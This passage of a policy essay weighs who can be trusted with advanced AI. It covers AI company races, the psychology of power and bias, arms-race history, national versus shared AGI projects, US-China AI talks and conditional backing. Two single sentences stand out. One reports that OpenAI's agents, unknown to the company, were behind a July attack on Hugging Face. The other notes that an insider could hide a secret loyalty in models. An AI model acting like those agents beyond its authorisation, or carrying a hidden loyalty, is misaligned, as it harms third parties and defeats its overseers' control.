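Many people who stay at these companies say that if they left, someone less careful would replace them. This argument is sound in some cases. Suppose two engineers are equally skilled, but only one would report a dangerous test result. If the careful one takes the job, the company works no faster than it would with the other, and it is more likely to learn about the result.

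But companies usually make an offer because they think the candidate is better than the alternatives. If so, the careful engineer also helps the company build more powerful systems sooner. The argument therefore works best for someone who is unusually cautious but not unusually skilled, or who works mostly on safety. It is weak for a brilliant pretraining researcher who never makes decisions about safety.

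Companies use the same reasoning about themselves. Altman used it about Google in 2015, and Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Carlsmith believes that the only acceptable reason for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else would otherwise build it. He doesn't think this obliges Anthropic to shut down alone, since some competitors say they would carry on. But he wants the company to be ready to join a general halt. He also thinks that it may at some point need to leave the race by itself, though he wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

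Each AI company gives people a stronger excuse to start another. OpenAI was founded because its founders feared DeepMind, and Anthropic because its founders distrusted OpenAI. Each founding was defensible on its own, but together they produced more competitors than any of the founders wanted.

The replacement argument also depends on people leaving one at a time. A company can replace Coxon, but it could not quickly replace most of its researchers. OpenAI's staff forced the board to take Altman back by threatening to quit together. Employees could use the same threat to make a company keep a safety promise.

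## Why do people misjudge who can be trusted with power?

The early backers of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic often knew the founders personally and had thought hard about their motives, but the companies' later actions still surprised several of them. Most people overrate their own morality and scrutinise evidence less when it favours their own side. They also read too much into how well a leader behaves while others can still stop him. Anyone who feels sure about one contender therefore has reason to ask where that confidence comes from, though some contenders may still be better than others.

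### Why is helping one side so appealing?

Karnofsky expected many people to settle on the competition frame for reasons he did not think were good. In his Cold Takes post, he wrote that people get more excited about helping good people beat bad people than about preventing a disaster that would hurt everyone, especially one caused by something as impersonal as sloppy design. People also find it easier to fear a hostile government than to fear losing a good long-term future by rushing this century. Misaligned AI sounds like science fiction, so people who worry about it find that others picture *The Terminator*.

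Money has the same effect, because speeding up a country's or company's AI work can be lucrative and exciting, while arguing for delay is much less so. Karnofsky also thought people would be overconfident about who the "good guys" are, a warning that applies to him too, given his ties to Anthropic.

Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article, goes further and claims that executives and officials use the Chinese threat to justify an unpopular expansion of AI. It cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their area. It also quotes the businessman Kevin O'Leary, who said on CNN that China would take the lead if Americans stopped building data centres. O'Leary wants to build a nine-gigawatt data centre in Utah despite strong local opposition, so he has an obvious interest in that argument. But the article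 doesn't show that he disbelieves it, and his interest doesn't make it false. The sensible response is to look for support from people who would not profit from it.

The caution frame is attractive too, because warning of catastrophe brings attention and sometimes grants, and refusing to take sides can feel virtuous. Karnofsky's reasons explain why the competition frame might be more popular than it deserves, but they can't show that it is wrong.

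### How moral do people think they are?

In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) asked 270 people recruited online to rate themselves and the average person from 1 to 7 on 30 traits. For trustworthiness, people rated themselves 6.1 on average and the average person 4.3.

A gap like that is not irrational in itself. People know far more about themselves than about strangers, so it makes sense to rate strangers cautiously, near the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay allowed for this by measuring how similar the participants' descriptions of themselves were. They then worked out how highly people could consistently rate themselves, given what they thought of others, and counted anything above that as irrational. By this measure, 90% of participants inflated their moral traits, compared with 81% for traits such as competence and determination and 50% for traits such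 as warmth. Participants' descriptions of themselves were also most alike on moral traits, with nearly everyone claiming the same virtues, which few attributed to the average person.

Ziano, Mok and Feldman (2020), in *Replication and Extension of Alicke (1985) Better-Than-Average Effect*, repeated a 1985 study of people's tendency to rate themselves above average. They asked 1,573 Americans about 149 traits and again found that people considered desirable traits more true of themselves than of others.

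People who feel morally superior don't necessarily behave any better or worse. Tappin and McKay, in *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, ran two experiments, with 827 and 825 people, after publishing their plans. In one experiment, a player could send up to 20 cents to a stranger, who received three times that amount and decided how much to return. In the other, a player chose how much of 30 cents to share with a stranger who had no say. The players who felt most morally superior were neither more nor less trusting, trustworthy or fair than the rest.

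Experiments with stakes of a few cents can't show what someone would do with an army of robots. The studies also compare individuals with an average person, rather than governments with each other. But they do suggest that a leader's sincere belief in his own decency is poor evidence of it, since most people believe the same about themselves. Tappin and McKay also partly defend thinking less of others, because trusting a cheat may do more harm than distrusting an honest person. Misplaced trust is more dangerous when the person would be hard to remove.

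### Does evidence look better when it helps one's own side?

In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. Both groups thought the study that supported their own view was better conducted.

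Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 later experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019). Participants judged matching information that differed only in which political side it helped, and they rated it more favourably when it helped their own. The bias was moderate, with a correlation of roughly 0.25, and about equally strong among liberals and conservatives.

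The same thing happens with countries. Stuart Oskamp found in 1965 that American students judged the same actions more favourably when the United States took them than when the Soviet Union did. An American today might see China's official statements on AI safety as propaganda and the voluntary White House accord as progress, while a Chinese official might think the opposite.

Some of this may be reasonable. A person with good grounds for a belief should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it. In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued that most such experiments can't distinguish this kind of suspicion from loyalty to a side. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock also found in three large experiments that people generally shifted their views in the direction of the evidence they read, even when it was unwelcome. So supporters of a company or country can change their minds,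 but they may need stronger evidence to accept bad news about their own side than about a rival.

### Does power change people?

In an 1887 letter reproduced by Econlib, the historian Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt and that any presumption should be "against holders of power, increasing as the power increases". An article in Fair Observer claims that hundreds of studies have since proved him right, and that people who gain power become more likely to lie, cheat and take sweets from children.

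*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) found that making people feel powerful for a short time had no significant overall effect on whether they helped others. It combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people. The results varied with how visible the behaviour was to other people.

Other findings are just as mixed:

- *When those who know do share* reports a series of experiments on whether power makes people keep useful information from their group. Only the first, which was small, gave some sign that it does.
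- Lamprinakos and colleagues found in 2024 that power could make people cheat more or less, depending on what they had been thinking about beforehand.
- A review of more than 400 studies led by Tyler Sabey found that power amplifies people's emotions and the traits they already have, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026).

Some older work deserves extra caution. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* warns that many of the experiments were small and used unrepresentative participants, and that any paper involving Diederik Stapel needs checking. Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who admitted to making up data, co-authored a prominent 2010 paper that found power makes people more hypocritical, though its lead author says investigators cleared the paper.

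Hardly any of this research concerns extreme power. Someone who plays the boss in a laboratory has to follow the experimenter's rules and gives up the role when the session ends. If power mostly amplifies existing traits, the effect on a decent leader might be small, but outsiders would have to know a leader's traits before he gets power.

### Who reaches the front?

Powerful people may misbehave because people prone to misbehaving are more likely to gain power. *Cheating at the Top* found that dominance, a tendency to assert oneself over others, explained dishonesty more consistently than power did. It argues that power and dishonesty should be most closely linked where people compete for positions or put themselves forward, and less so where positions rotate. AI companies and presidential elections both involve fierce competition.

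The economist Frank Knight put this more harshly in a passage that Econlib (2015) quotes. He compared the chance that people in power would dislike having power with the chance that an "extremely tender-hearted person" would become a whipping-master on a slave plantation. This is unfair to many officials, but everyone who runs a frontier AI company wanted to run one.

In *Does power corrupt?*, Ajeya Cotra suspects that corrupt people gain power more reliably than power corrupts people. Her example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who went to prison for fraud. She thinks he was much the same person before and after he became a billionaire. She points out that good people should avoid power if it corrupts, but should seek it if the problem is that corrupt people do. Martin Luther King and Nelson Mandela probably sought power, and Cotra sees few clear cases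 of people who sought it to improve the world and then became corrupt.

One of her readers replied that selection should worry good people as well, because nobody knows themselves perfectly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that they would misuse power. If people who would misuse power are four times as likely to get it as people who wouldn't, that chance rises to about 31% once this person gets it. If they are nine times as likely, it rises to 50%.

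Both explanations imply that the people in the lead are riskier than people picked at random, so a backer doesn't need to settle which one is right.

Another reader described how well-meaning people can fail without becoming corrupt. Many Republican politicians and staff kept quiet about their doubts over Trump so that they would still have influence when it mattered more, but for most of them that moment never came. Anyone who joins an AI company to speak up later could make the same mistake.

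### How much does a good record show?

Good conduct in ordinary times reveals little about whether a leader would give up extreme power, and a simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows why. Of 100 hypothetical leaders, 50 would give it up and 50 would not.

Suppose that out of 100 leaders, 50 would give up extreme power and 50 would not. If 90% of the first group and 60% of the second have a good record in ordinary times, then 75 leaders have a good record, and 45 of them would give up extreme power. A good record therefore raises the chance that a leader would give up extreme power only from 50% to 60%. The increase is small because ambitious people also behave well while they still need allies and others can still punish them.

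Now suppose a leader has made a binding commitment that demands a sacrifice, such as giving outsiders real power to dismiss him. Suppose also that half of the leaders who would give up extreme power make such a commitment, but only 10% of the others do. Then 25 leaders of the first kind and five of the second have made one, so the chance that this leader would give up extreme power rises to 83%. The commitment is much stronger evidence because a leader who meant to keep power would usually avoid it.

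Selection lowers the starting chance that a leader at the front would give up power. If people who would keep power are three times as likely to get there as people who would give it up, that chance is 25% instead of 50%. The table assumes that the record and the commitment are independent evidence.

| What outsiders know | Chance he would give up power, starting from 50% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
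| Nothing more | 50% | 25% |
| Good record in ordinary times | 60% | 33% |
| Costly, binding commitment | 83% | 63% |
| Both | 88% | 71% |
| He could have made the commitment but did not | 36% | 16% |

Supporters tend to notice the promises a leader makes and can easily overlook the bottom row, but it also matters if he could have accepted binding limits and chose not to.

Even a little loyalty can badly distort a supporter's judgment of whether a leader is trustworthy. Suppose a supporter believes that only 20% of untrustworthy leaders keep a good record, when the true figure is 60%. A good record then seems to raise the chance that the leader is trustworthy from 50% to 82%, almost as much as a binding commitment would. The supporter has done the arithmetic correctly but has underestimated how easily an untrustworthy leader can keep a good record.

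This example also depends on the commitment being binding. If a leader can revoke a commitment, or his staff would help him escape it, as most of OpenAI's staff did in 2023, it is closer to a good record than to a constraint.

### Why distrust one's own reasons for taking power?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, is similarly doubtful of anyone who thinks they should be in charge. In a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they are better than the people in power, and then to abuse power once they have it, because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants. In his account, they don't plan the abuse, even unconsciously. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware".

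If he is right, a person's feeling that their taking power would be best for everyone is weak evidence that it would be. He therefore recommends a rule that seems to contradict itself: "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe". A weaker rule, against seizing power when doing so only seems to benefit everyone, would not work because people would answer that in their case it really does.

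Yudkowsky still judges actions by their consequences, but he thinks people with unreliable judgement get better results from following a firm rule than from deciding each case on its merits. He would not impose the rule on a well-designed AI, because he sees corruption by power as a specific human adaptation that would not appear in a machine by default. He wrote this long before companies trained AI models on huge amounts of human writing, from which a model might learn human habits.

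The evolutionary story is speculative. Many hunter-gatherer groups resisted anyone who tried to dominate them, so it is unclear how often our ancestors had the chance to seize power and abuse it. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that people who would abuse power are usually as convinced of their good intentions as people who would not. Suppose that 95% of leaders who would give up extreme power sincerely believe they would give it up, and that 90% of leaders who would keep it believe the same about themselves. If we initially thought a leader had a 50% chance of giving up power, learning that they sincerely believed they would do so should raise our estimate to only 51%.

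The rule forbids cheating, so people can still run for office or build a successful company. It is easiest to follow when refusing power leaves it with nobody. If somebody will have the power anyway, refusing it might hand it to someone worse, which is what OpenAI's founders feared about Google. That can be true, but it is also a convenient belief for an ambitious person, so anyone who claims a rival is about to win needs better evidence than their own sense of urgency.

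### When was the rival further behind than people feared?

The scientists who feared a German atomic bomb had good reasons at first. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and its government was as dangerous as people thought. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the German project never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The American project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

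The Germans misjudged the race too. After Germany surrendered, the British held ten German scientists at a country house and secretly recorded them. When news of Hiroshima arrived, Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, at first refused to believe it.

In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Joseph Rotblat explained why so few of his colleagues left the Manhattan Project with him once Germany was no longer a threat. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing four decades later and may not have remembered the words exactly. If he remembered correctly, people who had joined to beat Germany were by then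 helping to build a weapon against the Soviet Union.

The belief in a missile gap grew out of poor information and vested interests. In December 1957, American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961 they had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, and even that was too high. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, had usually given higher estimates than the Army and Navy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made the misjudgment worse by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

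Qian describes American worries about China catching up in AI, which have some of the same causes. Companies that want faster growth or tighter export controls gain when people fear that China is close, and Chinese companies gain customers by appearing close. But outsiders can test Chinese models, whereas they could not test Soviet missiles in 1957, so they are less likely to badly misjudge the current gap, at least for released models.

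### When was the fear justified?

American intelligence also made the opposite mistake. In July 1949 it thought the Soviet Union would most probably get an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one that August. Spies inside the American project had helped them.

Biological weapons are a more troubling case. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that plausible. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had once taken the meat story seriously, published a study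 with colleagues showing that the victims had been downwind of the laboratory.

In this case, people who dismissed the suspicion as Cold War prejudice were wrong. In the German case, people were right about how bad the rival was but wrong about how close it was. These are separate judgements, and evidence for one is of little use in judging the other. Xinjiang shows how the Chinese government can use technology against its own people, but not whether it is about to overtake the United States in AI.

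A handful of famous cases show that someone who always discounts such fears will sometimes be badly mistaken, but they can't show how often the fears are exaggerated.

### What would calibrated confidence look like?

People who correct for bias towards their own side can still have good reason to trust some sides more than others. Suppose an American gives the American government a 90% chance of giving up extreme power and the Chinese government a 10% chance. After reading about bias, she moves both figures halfway towards 50%, which gives 70% and 30%. The gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 40, which is still large. If she had started with 60% for one American company and 50% for another, the same correction would leave a gap of only five points, which would hardly justify accepting much extra risk of catastrophe to help the first company.

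The correction should also depend on the kind of evidence. Trump's supporters and opponents can both check that he left office in 2021, but a feeling that a chief executive is thoughtful is much more likely to reflect the observer's sympathies.

Someone's confidence is calibrated when the events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock analysed more than 80,000 forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics, and found that the experts were generally overconfident.

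A calibrated backer would give each claim its own probability. She might be 90% sure that American institutions restrain leaders better than Chinese institutions do, 60% sure that one company is more careful than another, and well under 50% sure that any particular leader would give up extreme power. She would also write down in advance what would change her mind, and ask whether she would excuse a rival for behaviour she excuses in the side she backs.

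Nobody can check a forecast about extreme power until someone has it, and by then it may be too late to act on the result. But backers can test their judgement by predicting smaller things, such as whether Anthropic will let METR publish a finding that seriously damages the company, whether the OpenAI Foundation will appoint a second director who doesn't also sit on the company's board, or whether the administration will obey the next Supreme Court ruling against it. If the company or government they back keeps doing worse than they predicted, they should also become less confident that it can be trusted with extreme power.

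## What are the alternatives to backing one leader?

Someone who gives a company only a 60% chance of using great power well may prefer a plan that still works if the company uses it badly. Western countries could keep several AI companies at similar strength instead of merging them into one national project. A group of governments could build advanced AI together, or the United States and China could agree on limits. People can also keep supporting particular companies and governments, but with conditions.

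| Arrangement | Danger of entrenchment | Danger of misaligned AI | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several Western companies of similar strength | Lower: they can expose and replace one another | Higher, unless rules slow the race | Nobody, though binding rules need legislators |
| One national project | Much higher | Unclear | The president, Congress and the companies |
| A project that several governments share | Lower, if no member can act alone | Lower if it replaces other projects, higher if it adds one | The United States and its main allies |
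| An agreement between the United States and China | Little change | Much lower if it limits training, little change so far | Both leaders |
| Support on conditions | Lower, if the conditions limit the leader's power | Depends on the conditions | Only the backer |

### Several companies or one national project?

Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI raise the question of whether Western companies should pool their work on AGI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares how one project and several would affect racing, security and concentration of power.

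A merged project would have no Western competitor to beat, so its managers would have less reason to skimp on safety. With all the West's chips, it might also get further ahead of China. A bigger lead would give it more time to pause at the most dangerous stage, between AI that matches people and AI far beyond them. Thieves would have fewer systems to attack, and the government would probably help defend those systems.

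Each extra project is also another chance for somebody to build misaligned AI. If five projects each carried an independent 10% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 41%. The true figure would be lower because companies use similar methods and would often succeed or fail together.

Forethought doubts that merging would slow the race with China. The Chinese government might respond by merging its own companies' work, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan. A president who had created the merged project to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause, however large the lead. Bureaucracy might slow the work, which would please people who want more time but not those who want a bigger lead.

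The effect of merging projects on security is also uncertain. One large project would be a more tempting target, and if it grew big enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. China has more resources than almost any other potential thief and would have the strongest motive, so merging would probably do more to stop criminals and weaker states than to stop China.

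Competition also has some safety benefits beyond those Anthropic claims for its "race to the top". Companies look for faults in each other's models and try to build safer products when customers can tell which ones are safer.

The main objection to a merged project is that it would remove several checks at once:

- No rival company would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, so an insider could more easily hide a secret loyalty in the models.
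- Companies with rivals have to sell their best models quickly. A single project could keep its models to itself, and everyone else would have weaker AI.
- There is only one president, whose attention is limited. A single project would probably work more closely with the White House than any of several companies could, and the two would be less independent of each other.

A government could build in some protections, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and barring the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But a government can reverse its own policies, and Forethought has seen no plan that explains what would stop such a project from ignoring the rules once it had enormous power. Forethought considers the overall effect of merging very unclear, but its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good.

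Two years later, this analysis looks too hopeful about regulation. Forethought believed regulation could control the worst effects of racing between Western companies, but at the end of 2026 the main national restraint on American companies was a voluntary accord. The worry about concentrated power looks better founded. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon had to look for another supplier, and the public learned what the Pentagon wanted to do with AI. The managers of a national project would have worked for the government, so they could hardly have refused in the same way.

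In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, having fewer teams is usually safer, but the model leaves out what the winner does with its power. Until someone designs checks that a president could not easily remove, it seems better to keep several companies and put them all under the same binding rules on testing and security.

### A project that several governments share

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers whether governments should develop AGI together. *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English, but most of the series is unfinished research. In an interview for Forethought, Rose Hadshar discusses a US-led coalition based on Intelsat, the organisation that Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Such a coalition would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure, like a telephone network, rather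 than as a weapon or a scientific experiment.

Intelsat's own rules show how such a coalition could share power:

- Votes depended on investment. The United States started with 61%, western Europe had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them.
- Important decisions needed the American votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. The United States could therefore block anything, but it could not act without at least one European country.
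- As new members joined, the American share could fall, but not below 50.6%.
- From 1973, votes depended on how much each member used the satellites, and nobody could cast more than 40% of them.
- Any country in the International Telecommunication Union could join, and non-members could also buy capacity.

The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival called Intersputnik, but China joined Intelsat in 1977.

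Under rules like these, an American president who wanted the project's AI to serve him would need help from at least one allied government. The United States would begin with a majority and give it up through a process agreed at the start, which is much easier to accept than losing control immediately.

Votes matter only if the losing side can't ignore them, and this is harder to ensure for AI than for satellites. A model runs in data centres, and the government of the country hosting them could seize them after losing a vote. To prevent this, members would have to spread the data centres across several countries, or split the digital keys that unlock the model so that no single government held them all.

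The United States also had a practical reason to share control of Intelsat, because a satellite link to Europe was useless without a ground station there. American AI companies, however, already sell to most of the world without giving foreign governments a vote. The United States would probably share control only if its allies had something else it needed.

### What do smaller powers have to bargain with?

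America's allies control several stages of chip production that neither superpower can easily replace.

| Place | Main assets | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | ASML's chip-making machines, Zeiss's mirrors for them, and a market large enough to impose rules | No company near the frontier, and ASML needs American parts |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind's headquarters, Arm's chip designs and the government's AI Security Institute | Google owns DeepMind, and Japan's SoftBank owns most of Arm |
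| Japan | Chip-making equipment and most of the light-sensitive coatings that advanced factories use | Depends on the United States for defence |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the fast memory that AI chips need | Depends on the United States for defence |
| Taiwan | TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips | Faces a Chinese threat of force and depends on American arms |

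Together, these governments could prevent either superpower from adding much computing power, but Washington could retaliate much faster by withholding parts or military protection. They would probably do better to bargain for guaranteed access to the best models, seats for their own inspectors and a say in how the models treat their citizens.

They could also build a frontier model without the United States. That would create a centre of power outside Washington and Beijing, but it would take years and add another competitor to the race. They could instead require independent testing of any AI sold in their markets, which could make American and Chinese models safer without joining the race. The British institute already tests models from both countries.

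Smaller powers have some public support as regulators of AI. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own government and 47% did not.

Pew's 25 countries included nine EU members but not China, so these figures don't represent the world. Pew also asked about regulating AI, not building it, and the EU has no frontier company that might tempt it to relax its rules. Still, most people outside the United States would probably prefer an arrangement in which the US government needed someone else's consent.

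### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

By late November 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk regularly about AI and to report AI incidents to each other, but they had published almost no details. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

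At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the governments announced further talks and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) give the same account, apart from the Trump administration's preference for the term "super intelligence". The Greek site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not set a starting date for the channel, define an incident or list what each side would share.

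Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

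VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement is not in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua account in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control". But China's official summary does not mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes.

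Bessent's wording leaves a large gap between "any" military decision and "major" actions. It could let a commander approve an operation once and leave AI to choose every target, or it could require a commander to approve each strike. According to Centrum.cz, President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more than nuclear weapons but is vaguer.

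*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on AI recommendations.

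聯合新聞網 reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced a result.

### Would an incident channel help?

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need to convince Beijing quickly that it was not under attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche thinks it is unclear how either government would do this now, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

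The US and Chinese governments would first need to learn about AI incidents in their own countries. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each should require its main AI companies to report serious incidents. California already has such a law, but the United States as a whole does not. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it.

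Even a good reporting law might not have helped during July's attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. If the victim had been Chinese, the American government would have had nothing to report at the time.

The Chinese side seems to want firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, says in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two countries need a common definition of serious risk. It also calls for reporting deadlines, consequences for failing to report, and a larger role for other countries. These proposals are sensible, though the account may be trying to make China look reasonable. If China failed to follow such rules, the failure would be easy to criticise.

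Few experts expect much more for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the two countries may not be able to agree on much more than they did in September. He says China trails the United States but is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, and Bessent told CNBC that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

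So far, the talks do little about misaligned AI, because nothing in them limits what anyone may train. They do even less about entrenchment. An agreement to keep AI under human control doesn't specify which humans, so each government could comply by giving all the control to its own leader. If the two governments ever agreed that only they could run the most powerful systems, everyone else would find it harder to restrain them.

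Unofficial contacts might help bring about something better. In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky suggests an AI version of Pugwash, the conferences at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project, helped found the conferences in 1957, and they contributed to the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963.

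### What could inspectors verify?

Some promises about AI would be much easier to check than others.

| Promise | What an inspector could check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| To report serious incidents | Whether a government had reported the incidents that later became public | Nobody may learn of the others |
| To test models before release | Test records, and new tests on the released model | Models that companies use only internally |
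| To limit the size of training runs | Chip numbers, electricity use and records on the chips | Secret data centres, and methods that need fewer chips |
| To keep humans in military decisions | Almost nothing from outside | A software update could remove the human in minutes |

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described a way to enforce limits on training. Chips would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they were working on. Inspectors would read the records of randomly chosen chips, and the owner would have to show that the fingerprints came from a permitted training run.

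Inspectors could check a small sample of chips, because a large training run uses so many. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). However, the method requires chips that resist tampering, and inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about. Sales records would help them find those chips, but China's growing domestic production would make this harder if the Chinese government refused to share its records.

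Trump and Xi have reportedly made the military promise, which is the hardest to verify. A promise about training runs would be a better basis for a treaty, but both governments would have to give up more, because it would slow their companies down.

### Support on conditions

People who can't negotiate a treaty can still decide what they want in return for their help. The procedure has four steps:

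1. *Name the criterion.* Choose one or two items from the earlier checklist, preferably those that limit what a leader can do.
2. *Demand evidence that an outsider can check.* A published finding that embarrassed the company counts. A good conversation with its chief executive does not.
3. *Fix in advance what would end the support.* Write it down, set a date for the review, and give the decision to someone with no stake in the result.
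4. *Prefer help that stays useful if the judgement proves wrong.*

Comparing support for a company with the alternatives can matter more than choosing the right company. Suppose that speeding up a company does 10 units of good if it is trustworthy and 10 units of harm if it is not. Paying for independent safety tests does 4 units of good in the first case and 3 in the second. If a donor is 60% sure the company is trustworthy, speeding it up does 2 units of good on average and the tests do 3.6. The donor would need to be more than about 68% sure for speeding up the company to be the better choice.

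Suppose a donor wants to give $3 million to support a company she considers careful, provided outsiders can inspect it. She looks for a case where evaluators published something the company disliked, and finds METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report. She decides to pay $1 million a year, and to stop if the company ends the evaluators' access or prevents them from publishing a serious finding.

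Then she asks who should get the money. It would make almost no difference to a company that raises billions, but a non-profit evaluator that takes no payment from AI companies depends on donors, and it could use the same methods on any company that took the lead. She therefore gives it to the evaluator, a decision that depends much less on her opinion of the company.

A researcher has a job offer from a frontier AI company and cares most about whether it keeps its promises when doing so is against its interests. He compares old and new versions of its safety policy, asks former employees why they left, and checks his contract for any clause that would stop him criticising the company. He tells a friend that he will resign if the company releases a model that its policy forbids, or weakens the policy shortly before such a release. They agree to review whether he should stay every six months.

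He also saves a year's living costs and treats his unvested shares as worthless, because otherwise he might find reasons to stay. He chooses between two teams and joins the one that publishes ways to detect dangerous behaviour, since other companies can use its results. Making the company's next model more capable would mostly help the company, and he would regret doing that if he was wrong about its leaders.

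A member of Congress is considering a bill to give AI companies faster permits and cheap public land for data centres. She wants outsiders to be able to inspect the companies and Congress to have AI as good as the president's. She would support the bill if companies gave Congress the same access as the White House and let the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, verify it. The benefits would expire after two years unless Congress renewed them, and a company that broke the terms would have to pay the money back.

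The CHIPS and Science Act is a precedent for attaching conditions to subsidies. It barred companies that took its subsidies from substantially expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years, and let the government reclaim the money if they did. A legislator could also favour spending that helps whoever leads, such as power lines, better protection against theft and a national system for reporting incidents.

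A company can avoid a backer's conditions by finding a less demanding backer. The first investors in OpenAI and Anthropic lost much of their influence once larger ones arrived. One donor's threat to leave will rarely change what a company does, though leaving will stop her from paying for something she opposes. Conditions are more effective when many employees demand the same ones, or when a backer controls something scarce, such as permits, electricity or a large government contract.

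Backers may also choose the wrong conditions. A company can meet a condition about evaluators while its founders make themselves harder to remove. More conditions would catch more of these cases, but would also make it easier for backers to find an excuse to leave or stay. Two or three clear conditions are probably better than a long list.

### Help for whoever leads

In the same Cold Takes post, Karnofsky lists a few kinds of work that he considers useful whichever country or company gets ahead:

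- *Research on alignment.* He includes training AI to follow human feedback, understanding how models reason, preventing extremely bad judgements on inputs designed to fool them, and theoretical work on AI that is very advanced but still predictable.
- *Research on strategy.* It would help to know how quickly AI will improve, whether governments or companies should build it, and what a leader should actually do with its advantage.
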